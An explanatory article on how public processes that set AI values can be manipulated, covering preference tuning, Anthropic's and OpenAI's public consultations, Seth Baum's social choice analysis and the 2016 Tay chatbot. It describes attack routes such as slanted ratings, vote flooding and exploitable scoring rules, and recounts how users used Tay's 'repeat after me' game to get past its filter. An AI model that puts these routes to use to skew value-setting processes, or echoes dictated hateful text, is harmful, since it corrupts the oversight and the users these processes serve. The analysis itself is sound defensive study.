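# Manipulation and capture of public processes that set AI values

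## How AI systems take values from the public

A participatory value process is any procedure by which members of the public help decide what an AI system should value or how it should behave. The need arises mainly with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. Their developers must decide questions people disagree about, such as when to refuse a request, how to handle political argument, or how blunt to be with someone in distress. Developers mostly decide these questions themselves, but since 2023 some have asked the public, partly to make their choices more legitimate and partly because a small staff cannot foresee what everyone else will find harmful.

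Anyone can take part in a process open to the public, including people who want a result that the wider public would not choose. They may send a chatbot abusive messages, give false ratings, vote under many names or gain control of the rules. Their influence depends on how public input reaches the finished model and who can reject it along the way. Public input reaches models through live conversations, ratings that developers use in training, and consultations that produce principles for a model.

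### Conversation and ratings

A language model produces each reply from the text in front of it, so a user's messages affect its replies. In many systems, that influence ends with the conversation. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes models that could use only the text of the current conversation (the context window) and kept nothing from earlier ones unless the user pasted it back in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also did not train that generation on its users' prompts or outputs. Someone could talk such a model into odd behaviour, but this would not affect other users' conversations. One persistent user can affect strangers' conversations, however, if a developer lets a system store what people tell it, or update itself from their messages, and then serves the altered system to everyone.

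Preference tuning instead trains a model on recorded judgements, so that it produces the kinds of responses people rated well and avoids the kinds they rated badly. It usually works as follows.

1. The developer collects prompts and has the model write two or more responses to each.
2. People compare the responses and record which one they prefer.
3. From these records the developer trains a second model, the preference model, which gives any response a numerical score.
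4. The original model writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The people in the second step may be ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button, but they are often paid workers. Anthropic, for example, listed choosing preferred outputs among the tasks it gave to data workers on outside platforms.

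The third step needs a rule that turns choices into scores. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, count among the ideas from social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) that lie behind much preference tuning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

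P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is one half. If one answer leads by one point, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 73 per cent. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 per cent a gentle one. The best-fitting lead for the blunt answer is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. The raters have in effect voted, though none of them may have thought of it that way. The fourth step then rewards the higher score, so the tuned model moves towards the blunt answer for everybody, including the 40 per cent who preferred the gentle one.

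Ratings have a wider reach than conversation because the preference model uses patterns in them to score responses to prompts that nobody rated. A slanted batch of ratings can therefore change answers to questions the raters never saw. The procedure can also run without anyone reading the individual ratings.

### Principles written by the public

In a consultation, people propose or vote on rules in plain language, and the developer trains a model on the rules. Constitutional AI made this practical. Anthropic devised the method to replace part of the human rating with a written list of principles, called the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that a grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and decides which better fits a given principle. Those decisions train the preference model, and preference tuning then proceeds as above, with the grader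 model's reading of the principles in place of the raters' judgments.

Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution that the company used for its own products in 2023. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input into technology, ran an exercise to see what a constitution written by outsiders would look like. Anthropic has since changed the form of its constitution altogether, but few similar consultations have such a full record of each step.

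The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had no recent familiarity with generative AI, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted confused and off-topic statements.

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. The software uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to place users on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. The groups are based only on votes, not on age, party or income. In this exercise, the software found two groups.

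Huang and colleagues made one change to the standard design, requiring participants to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. The organisers supplied 21 statements at the start as examples of usable ones, including seven taken directly from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements on its own, using criteria agreed beforehand, and removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

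Dividing the votes by the surviving statements gives an average of about 139 votes each. The true figure may be lower, since some of the 38,252 votes may have gone to statements that the moderators later deleted. (The published totals do not quite fit together in any case. Both accounts of the exercise give 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people make 38. Thirty-four is what results from dividing the votes by the 1,127 submitted statements, so the figure may be a slip, or the total may include participants whom the organisers later excluded as invalid.)

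On these numbers, roughly one participant in seven voted on a typical statement, so the outcome for any one principle depended on far fewer people than the full sample of a thousand. If a statement had 139 votes, 80 per cent of them in favour, ten more votes against would lower its support to about 74 per cent, and thirty would lower it to 66. The actual selection rule was more demanding than a simple share. A statement scored well only if both opinion groups tended to agree with it, so a shift concentrated in one group would have counted for more.

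The consensus scores offered no natural cut-off for accepting public statements. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, fewer public ideas would have been accepted. Anthropic published two of the rejected statements as an example of conflict, one placing the common good above individual preferences and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups.

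Staff then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions to the grader model. One participant had written "Never sexually harass". A moderator expanded this to a full sentence about the AI and its users, and it became an instruction in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". When many people independently submit the same idea, merging their statements into one principle discards evidence of how much they care about it, and Anthropic said it was unsure it had made the right choice. But merging also removes most of the benefit of flooding the process with copies of one statement.

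The public list had 75 principles, against 58 in the company's constitution, and the two shared about half of their concepts. The public list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. All its principles had the same formal weight, including the one favoring the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" and the one against torture and slavery.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They performed about equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent correct for the public model, 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, a small difference that Anthropic described as the only clear one in its evaluations. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. They also used the same training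 prompts for both models, which the company later called a probable mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of the prompts. A principle could win the vote and survive every edit but still have little effect on the model, so an attacker who got a principle adopted this way could not be sure it would change the model's behaviour.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

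Every process that takes values from the public requires three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to record them (measurement) and how to combine the records (aggregation). The terms come from Seth Baum's work on social choice ethics for AI. In the 2023 exercise, these decisions were made as follows.

| Stage | Left at the end of it | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | 1,002 participants | The organisers, through a survey company | Standing |
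| Statements and votes | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes | Participants, within the Polis format | Measurement |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Collective Intelligence Project | Measurement |
| Consensus cut-off | 95 distinct ideas | The research team | Aggregation |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | The research team | Aggregation |
| Training | One experimental model | Anthropic | Aggregation |

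Moderation belongs under measurement because it determines which of the participants' views are recorded. Training belongs under aggregation because the choice of prompts and the balance between kinds of training data affect how much each principle counts. Anthropic discovered this by accident when its first models apologised for harmful remarks after a user had typed only "hey". The cause was too much data about harmlessness. The team fixed this by giving that data less weight, and participants had no say in the change.

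The other routes involve the same decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, but there they are easier to overlook. In preference tuning, standing goes to the people the developer hires or the users who click to give feedback. Their views are measured by having them choose between responses that somebody else wrote, and aggregated by fitting scores to those choices. A system that learns from live conversation gives standing to anyone who talks to it, and more to those who type more.

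### How far the developers bound themselves

An attacker who captures a public consultation can change an AI system's values only as far as the developer adopts the results, and so far developers have adopted little. In March 2024, Anthropic reported adding one of the 75 public principles to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles in that constitution were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023, before it consulted the public.

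In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which names several Claude models among its contributors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. In announcing it, Anthropic said that it had sought comments from outside experts and would probably do so again, but it described no public vote. Claude models use the document in training to generate example conversations and rank possible responses, and the company treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The public can only read it and send comments. A contributor to Lawfare left open whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend the text. The blogger thezvi argued in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it was too early to make the document hard to change, because it is a second draft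 at best and circumstances will shift quickly. That argument does not address who should be able to propose amendments.

In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. It later brought the work in-house under the name collective alignment. That work focuses on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

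For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects. They ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, but did not vote on the text of the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The differences were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and another AI model did the same in a parallel procedure. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company warned that changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Spec were the least likely to pass. It did not ask the participants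 whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

A follow-up in January 2026 moved further from any binding decision. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for judging responses to 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 participants per prompt. They offered the criteria as a tool for diagnosing how far a model departs from what the participants wanted, and stressed that the criteria represent those participants, not OpenAI.

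The dataset's scoring rule can give one person as much influence as sixteen. In the fuller version of the dataset, each criterion that a response satisfies adds its mean rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rated at an average of 5 therefore adds 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated, and a single person who wrote one and rated it 10 also added 10 points. This hardly matters in a diagnostic tool, but if the rule decided how a product behaves, it would invite people to manipulate the result by writing their own criteria and giving them extreme ratings.

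Other work in 2026 has left this arrangement in place. OpenAI says it is investing in this kind of public feedback, but the Spec is still a company document, which OpenAI revises. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference-tuning dataset from an existing values survey with nationally representative samples instead of running a new consultation. This gives an attacker no open vote to enter, but it also gives the public no say in how anyone uses the answers. Other proposals would hand control of AI systems to a dispersed membership, similar to the collectives that govern some cryptocurrency projects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that these proposals have yet to gain real adoption among mainstream developers.

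Someone who manipulated a consultation like Anthropic's or OpenAI's would only get a plainly worded proposal in front of a company employee, who could reject it. That discretion protects the model from a manipulated vote, but it also lets the company ignore an honest one. Ratings are probably the more rewarding target for now, because they go into training in bulk and contain no written proposal for a reviewer to reject. That would change if a developer promised to adopt whatever the public decided, because a binding vote would give the public real power and so give attackers more reason to manipulate it.

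## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

Anthropic recruited its 2023 participants through a survey company, so a disability organisation could not easily have sent its members to vote for the accessibility principle that later went into Claude's constitution. In an open consultation, the organisation could email its members a link and ask them to support such a principle. People who agree on all the facts might still disagree about whether the email is manipulation or ordinary politics, because "manipulation" has at least three established meanings and the email fits only the widest.

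### Three meanings of the word

Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) gives the broadest definition of manipulation. It studies AI systems that take their values from some aggregate of the values people hold, an approach Baum calls social choice ethics. He defines manipulation as any action that shifts the aggregate so that the outcome suits the person acting better, whether or not the action involves deceit. Teaching ethics counts because it changes students' values, and Baum points out that his own paper may change some readers' values too. He therefore accepts that some manipulations are good and some are neutral. The definition is useful for finding weaknesses because it covers nearly every way of steering a process, but calling an action manipulation in this sense doesn't imply that it is wrong.

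Social choice theorists usually define manipulation much more narrowly, as misreporting one's own preferences to get a better result. Suppose organisers will adopt whichever of three principles gets the most votes, and A has nine votes while B and C have 45 each. A participant whose favourite is A gains nothing by voting for it, but if she votes for B, her second choice, B wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under common conditions no voting rule can remove this incentive. The definition covers only what people do with their own ballots, so someone who frightens others into changing theirs is not manipulating in this sense.

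Moral philosophers usually contrast manipulation of other people with rational persuasion on one side and coercion on the other, but they have not agreed on what defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves out clear cases. The trickery account covers gaslighting but not nagging, and the pressure account covers emotional blackmail but not misdirection. Counting anything that fits at least one account as manipulation covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. In a public consultation, this kind of manipulation would include lying to participants about what a principle would do, or making members of a group ashamed to vote against the group's position.

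Some manipulation changes an outcome without changing anyone's mind. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls this situational manipulation, as opposed to psychological manipulation. In gerrymandering, for example, a party redraws the electoral districts, and the same votes produce a different winner. This seems manipulative even when the party does it openly, so accounts of manipulation based on deception or secrecy have trouble explaining it.

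A more useful definition of manipulation for judging a public process is influence that breaks the legitimate rules or purposes of the process. This definition excludes ethics teaching but still covers gerrymandering and lying to participants. It requires deciding which rules and purposes are legitimate, and Baum's work explains why that is so difficult.

### Changing the rules and working within them

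Baum classifies manipulations by which decision they affect (standing, measurement or aggregation) and by whether they change the design of the process or its implementation, his term for what happens once the design is fixed. The examples in the table are his.

| Decision | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
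| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

One cell is empty because Baum treats tampering with the count, for example by hacking, as a change to the design. The violent examples reflect his concern with very powerful future systems. He imagines one country that builds an AI system to follow the values of everyone alive, and a second that invests in weapons. The second country kills the population of the first, and the system then follows the values of the survivors. Past violence has a similar effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an honest count of everyone living today gives those values less weight than it would if those peoples had not suffered genocide.

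Milder versions could occur in any consultation. An opponent could tell people the wrong closing date, or an employer could refuse staff the time to take part. Baum puts encouraging people to participate under the same heading, though he calls it arguably more ethical. His table sorts manipulations by how they work, so it can't be used to tell right from wrong. It puts the disability organisation's email in the same cell as mass murder, and ethics teaching in the same cell as forced assimilation.

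Abuse by designers may be the hardest to detect. Designers can choose among several ethically defensible ways to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and can pick the one most likely to produce the result they want. In the 2023 exercise, the researchers based their cut-off for including principles on the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, a reason apparently unrelated to any particular principle. A team that chose the same cut-off to let in a favourite principle would have published the same results. Outsiders can also change a design by breaking into the system or by tricking or pressuring someone with authority over it.

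### The circularity argument

Baum argues in four steps that asking the public cannot settle which manipulations are wrong, even in a process that should follow the public's views.

1. A group's collective values depend on standing, measurement and aggregation.
2. The collective values cannot settle those three matters, because there are no collective values until somebody has settled them.
3. Whether a manipulation is good or bad depends on how somebody ought to settle them.
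4. So the standard for judging manipulation must come from outside the collective values.

Collective values depend on the method used to determine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses an example from the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet. Three people rank three options: the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the chair puts A against B first and the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with A against C makes B the winner. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's preferences. Measurement can matter as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the estimated annual rates ranged from −6 per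 cent to infinity.

The method matters less when people mostly agree. If all three people had ranked A first, A would have won in any order. Organisers could therefore run the same votes through several reasonable rules and rely only on results that hold under all of them. This would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide which rules were reasonable.

The claim of circularity is more open to challenge. Political philosophers call it the boundary problem, which Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* states as the question of who may take part in which decisions. One reply is that an earlier legitimate process can answer this question. A national legislature can define adulthood and ban vote-buying, and the organisers of an AI consultation can adopt those rules. This is not circular, because the legislature's voters and the consultation's participants are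 different groups under different rules. Baum partly accepts this reply, since one of his three proposed criteria for calling a manipulation good or bad is whether an existing social choice process supports or opposes it.

But the same question arises about the legislature. An earlier legislature decided who could vote for it, and so on back to some body that nobody elected. Baum notes that women first got the vote in the United States and elsewhere because men voted to give it to them. Some theorists have tried to stop the regress by looking for a voting rule that would choose itself if people used it to choose among rules. But choosing itself is weak evidence in a rule's favour, since a dictator asked to choose a system of government would presumably choose dictatorship.

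Few people believe that the rules of ordinary elections have never been legitimate, but the regress would imply this if a rule were legitimate only when a legitimate process had chosen it. It seems more plausible that a process gains legitimacy partly by letting in people it had excluded and allowing them to revise it. After women gained the vote, the larger electorate could confirm or reverse what the smaller one had decided. Organisers of an AI consultation could similarly let participants review the rules for the next round. Even so, the judgement that excluded people should be let in did not come from a vote.

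A different reply appeals to shared norms of procedure. People who disagree about almost everything else agree that voting twice is cheating, so organisers can forbid it without a vote. But if the norm has authority because most people hold it, someone must decide whom to count and how, and the argument is circular again. If it has authority because it is fair, it comes from outside the collective values, as Seth Baum claims. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) call this the bootstrapping problem in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Even a free and equal vote rests on normative assumptions that some of the people affected could reasonably reject.

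Baum's own criteria show that, in some of the gravest cases, whether manipulation is good or bad does not depend on standing, measurement and aggregation. One of the three criteria is whether a manipulation gives the process a better or worse specification of standing, measurement or aggregation. Campaigning for women's suffrage was good by this criterion, but killing opponents is neutral if standing belongs to all living adults, because the dead no longer have any. Condemning the killing requires one of the other two criteria, the law or an ethical theory that does not rest on social choice. Most people would condemn it without asking how votes were counted. This does not undermine Baum's conclusion, since the judgement against murder also comes from outside the collective values.

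The standard must come from outside the particular aggregate being judged, but it could come from an older election or a norm that almost everyone accepts. The argument does not show that experts or AI developers have special authority to supply it.

### Four tests for participants

Organisers can go a long way with norms that demand little and that most people already accept. Four seem to cover most cases.

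- Honest identity: each participant is one person, takes part once, and tells the truth about anything the organisers use to select or weight people, such as age or country.
- Sincere input: votes and ratings report what the participant thinks about the question asked.
- Entitlement: the participant belongs to the group that the organisers set out to hear.
- Openness about coordination: anyone who mobilises, instructs or pays participants does so where the organisers and other participants can find out.

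If participants are honest about who they are and entitled to take part, the process counts the right people, and if they are sincere, it records their real views. They also need to be open about coordinating, because coordination affects how much a majority shows. Organisers often treat a large majority as evidence that a principle is good. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 copy the recommendation of one organisation that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. Organisers can allow for this if they know about the coordination. Steingrüber and Baum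 warn that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for many questions about values.

How much openness matters also depends on why the organisers consult the public. Seth Baum separates the procedural reason, that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, from the hope that a crowd will be wise. A crowd's wisdom depends heavily on its members judging independently, but on the procedural view, people who all follow one organisation's advice each still have a claim to be heard.

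The people who design the process could satisfy all four tests and still write the rules to suit themselves. Openness would not help much, since disclosing that a district is gerrymandered does not make it fair. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a system for updating an AI's values through juries, warns that the choice of jury, questions and voting rule could make unrepresentative results look democratically legitimate. A better check is to have designers publish the rules before any votes come in, when it is harder to tell which rule favours whom.

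### Hard cases

The disability organisation passes all four tests if it sends its email publicly, its members vote sincerely, and the consultation is open to everyone. The email could still have a large effect. On a statement with the small number of votes typical of the 2023 exercise, thirty extra supporters would raise support from 70 per cent to about 75. If the consultation's organisers wanted the views of a representative sample, the same email would defeat their purpose, and members who had not been invited would fail the test of entitlement. The organisation could reply that accessibility affects its members more than most people. Some philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but organisers who accept this should build it into the rules, for example by reserving places for disabled participants.

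A sincere extremist also passes the tests, because they apply to conduct. Suppose a participant honestly believes that AI systems should help persecute a religious minority, and says so under his own name. His conduct is fine. Baum considers excluding antisocial people, much as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting, but observes that someone would first have to define who counts as antisocial, and that past definitions of madness now look mistaken. If this participant's view must never guide an AI system, the protection has to come from limits on what the public may decide.

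Paying raters for a particular answer plainly makes that answer insincere, but paying them for their time does not. A lobby might also pay only people who already agree with it to take part. Every vote would be sincere, but the lobby's money would have changed who turned up. Hiding the payments would fail the test of openness, but a lobby that disclosed them would pass all four tests, and the richer side would still gain an advantage. A process meant to give everyone an equal say therefore needs a separate rule against selective payment.

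Someone who votes as a joke for an AI that speaks only in pirate rhyme is not voting sincerely, unless he would really enjoy it. Whether his vote is sincere may also depend on how the question is worded. He may want the pirate for himself without thinking that everyone should have one, so asking what an AI should do for all its users calls for a different judgement. Organisers also cannot reliably tell a joke from an odd opinion. Serious answers can be hard to interpret too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that slogans often take the place of personal values when people answer in free text. Somebody who writes "Family Values" may be showing loyalty to a political side or summarising a considered view about child welfare, and perhaps could not say which.

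The firm is the hardest case. Suppose an AI company pays for an advertising campaign, under its own name, about the drawbacks of cautious models, and every fact in it is true. The participants who see it are entitled to vote, and do so honestly and under their own names. The campaign passes all four tests, but it may have left out other true facts about the harm that caution prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that selecting which accurate information to present can be manipulative. Framing can have a similar effect. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90 per cent survive than when told that 10 per cent die.

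Somebody has to choose which facts to present, but the company cannot use that as an excuse for choosing them to mislead. The encyclopedia compares this to a passenger on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people and uses that as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The sincerity test misses the problem because it checks whether votes match opinions, not how people formed those opinions. The political theorist Keith Dowding usefully adds that persuaders should appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. A company would fail this test if its own staff would think the advertisements too one-sided to rely on. Outsiders can seldom check this, so balanced information from the organisers is probably the more practical remedy.

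### Where the tests conflict

Checking identity can make people less sincere. A participant with an unpopular opinion may give it honestly only if nobody can trace it back to her, which is one reason elections use secret ballots. Openness can also conflict with entitlement. An organisation for a persecuted minority may be unable to coordinate in public without exposing its members, who have as much right to take part as anyone else. Open coordination can also reduce sincerity, as when a group publishes a list of recommended votes and its members follow it without reading the statements.

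The tactical voter who abandoned her favourite principle passes every test except sincerity. Calling her a cheat seems harsh, because the voting rule made an honest vote useless to her. Failing different tests should therefore have different consequences. Organisers can reasonably remove votes that fail on identity or entitlement, because those votes should never have counted. Insincerity is harder to prove and often results from poor design, so it makes more sense to change the design than to punish voters. Hidden coordination should first be disclosed, and votes should be discarded only if the people behind it broke a rule published in advance.

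### Limiting what the public may decide

Baum rejects leaving social choice systems unprotected, and suggests that designers could partly avoid the problem by using an ethical theory that does not depend on what people value. For example, a system that maximises happiness would not change course if someone changed public opinion. But its designers could still distort the theory, and an attacker might alter people's capacity for happiness instead of their values.

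He also describes a hybrid, in which the system mainly maximises total wellbeing and follows the public's wishes wherever doing so would not significantly reduce wellbeing. A manipulated vote could then do only limited damage, though someone would have to decide how large a reduction counts as significant. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* treats the scope of a democratic body's agenda as a separate question from who belongs to the body. A hybrid restricts the scope but can leave membership open to everyone. OpenAI already leans towards restricting scope, since it is reluctant to let public input change the highest-ranking rules of its Model Spec.

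Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a more detailed division. They would have developers train AI systems to be as competent as possible within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system that cannot help without breaking a constraint would refuse. It could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer testimonial. Within these constraints, different communities could have different conventions and settle legitimate conflicts of value in their own ways. Kazeev and Phan are mainly worried about honest preferences, because people tend to reward flattery over correction, but the constraints would also limit what an attacker could gain. A group that swung a vote in favour of denying a historical fact still could not make the system deny it.

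The floor would then become the more valuable target, because an organised interest that controlled the definition of accuracy or lawfulness could achieve more than one that won many votes about tone. Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that the floor's contents also reflect cultural assumptions. Its constraints can also conflict where a government has power over the developer. If the law requires a model to assert something false, they say, no output can satisfy both honesty and accuracy, and the developer must obey or leave the market.

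The democratic case for keeping the public involved starts from disagreement about values. Steingrüber and Baum observe that nobody, not even an expert, can simply demonstrate which values are correct. Giving the people affected a say could justify the choice politically without a theoretical proof. One version of the case holds that people know better than experts what is good for them. Another holds that without their say, an AI system may force other people's values on them. For example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat would force those values on its owner if she had no practical way to shop without it. If she could easily switch to another assistant, the refusal would not coerce her, so competition between differently trained systems could reduce the need for a public vote. Steingrüber and Baum think neither argument settles the matter, and they favour combining expert judgement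 with public input and guarding against monopoly.

*Position* raises the opposite worry. If enough participants hold values that violate the floor, a fair procedure may endorse them. This is a good reason to restrict the agenda, but a weak one for abandoning public input. Most disputes about how blunt or cautious a model should be involve nothing like the extremist's proposal, and the people who use the model have relevant experience that its developers lack. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that recent work on democratic control of AI stresses continuing oversight and representation as well as aggregating feedback. With continuing oversight, people could find and reverse a manipulated result.

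Excluding the public would not prevent manipulation either. Baum accepts that designers, or outsiders who influence them, can distort any ethical framework. He writes that if one person chooses an AI system's values alone, that person is the only one with standing. If a few employees choose the values, or write a floor by themselves, an attacker could sway just those employees instead of hundreds of participants.

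## Tay and later chatbots steered by their users

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of the public corrupting an AI system. Within a day it was praising Hitler. Strangers dictated many of its posts, but nobody has publicly shown that they changed how it answered anyone else. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim, often made about Tay, that a machine that learns from everyone will learn the worst.

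### What Microsoft released

Tay's website, which Ftrain's *Meet Tay* quoted at the time, described a research project on "conversational understanding" and said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft's account of what went wrong, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that Tay was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture.

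Microsoft published little about Tay's design. It said it had built Tay by mining public data and by using AI and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians, but Fortune (2016) noted at the launch that the company did not specify the AI technologies. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also had games, including one in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Readers therefore could not tell whether a given post came from a comedian, a hand-written rule or a statistical model.

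Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That aim may explain why the tests didn't show how Tay would respond to uncooperative users, since people who join a user study mostly want an ordinary conversation. XiaoIce's good record was also weak evidence of how Tay would behave because, as New America points out, XiaoIce operated in a society that restricts speech more tightly.

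### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went live on 23 March on Twitter and two messaging services, and anyone with an account could write to it. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, appeared at 11 in the morning. For almost six hours the board's users provoked Tay more or less at random, which amused them but, in Thomas's view, did Tay no damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever he wrote after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example.

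From then on, users could choose Tay's words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described a user who tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark in conversation. Tay declined to comment on such issues, so he got the remark through the repeat game instead. Tay evidently had some protection against hostile conversation, but not against text entered through the game. A filter on every outgoing post could have caught the remark either way.

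Tay posted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, roughly 100 times a minute, so staff could not have read each post before it appeared. It signed off shortly after midnight, and Microsoft took it offline and spent hours deleting the worst posts. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay got stuck in a loop, telling itself and several other accounts several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. It filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, apparently without any attacker's involvement.

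Microsoft's explanation shifted over the first two days. In a 24 March statement reproduced in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), it said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were treating it. In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Lee wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft took full responsibility for a "critical oversight". The first statement suggests that Tay learned from users, while the other two fit the repeat function better. But Lee never specified the vulnerability, as BBC's *Tay* (2016) pointed out.

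### Echoing, context and learning

Reports on Tay often did not distinguish between three ways a user can influence a chatbot. In echoing, the system copies the user's words into its reply. In a context effect, the text in the system's input changes its reply but not the system itself. In learning, people's messages change the system, so it answers differently even when those messages are no longer in its input.

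Symbols make the difference between echoing, context effects and training easier to see. Let x be everything the system reads before it replies, y the reply, and θ (theta) the stored numbers set during training. The system draws its reply from a probability distribution, P_θ(y | x). Echoing copies part of x into y. A context effect changes x, which changes the probabilities but leaves θ fixed. Training changes θ, so the probabilities change even for a stranger who sends the same x as before.

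A shared store of past messages also leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged, but if the chatbot uses those messages in later conversations, a user who didn't write them may be unable to tell the effect from that of training.

| Influence | Whose replies it can alter | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing | The user who dictates the words | The user stops |
| Context effect | Anyone whose conversation includes the text | The text drops out of the input |
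| Shared store | Anyone whose message calls up a stored entry | The operator deletes the entry |
| Training | Potentially every user | The operator retrains the system or restores an old version |

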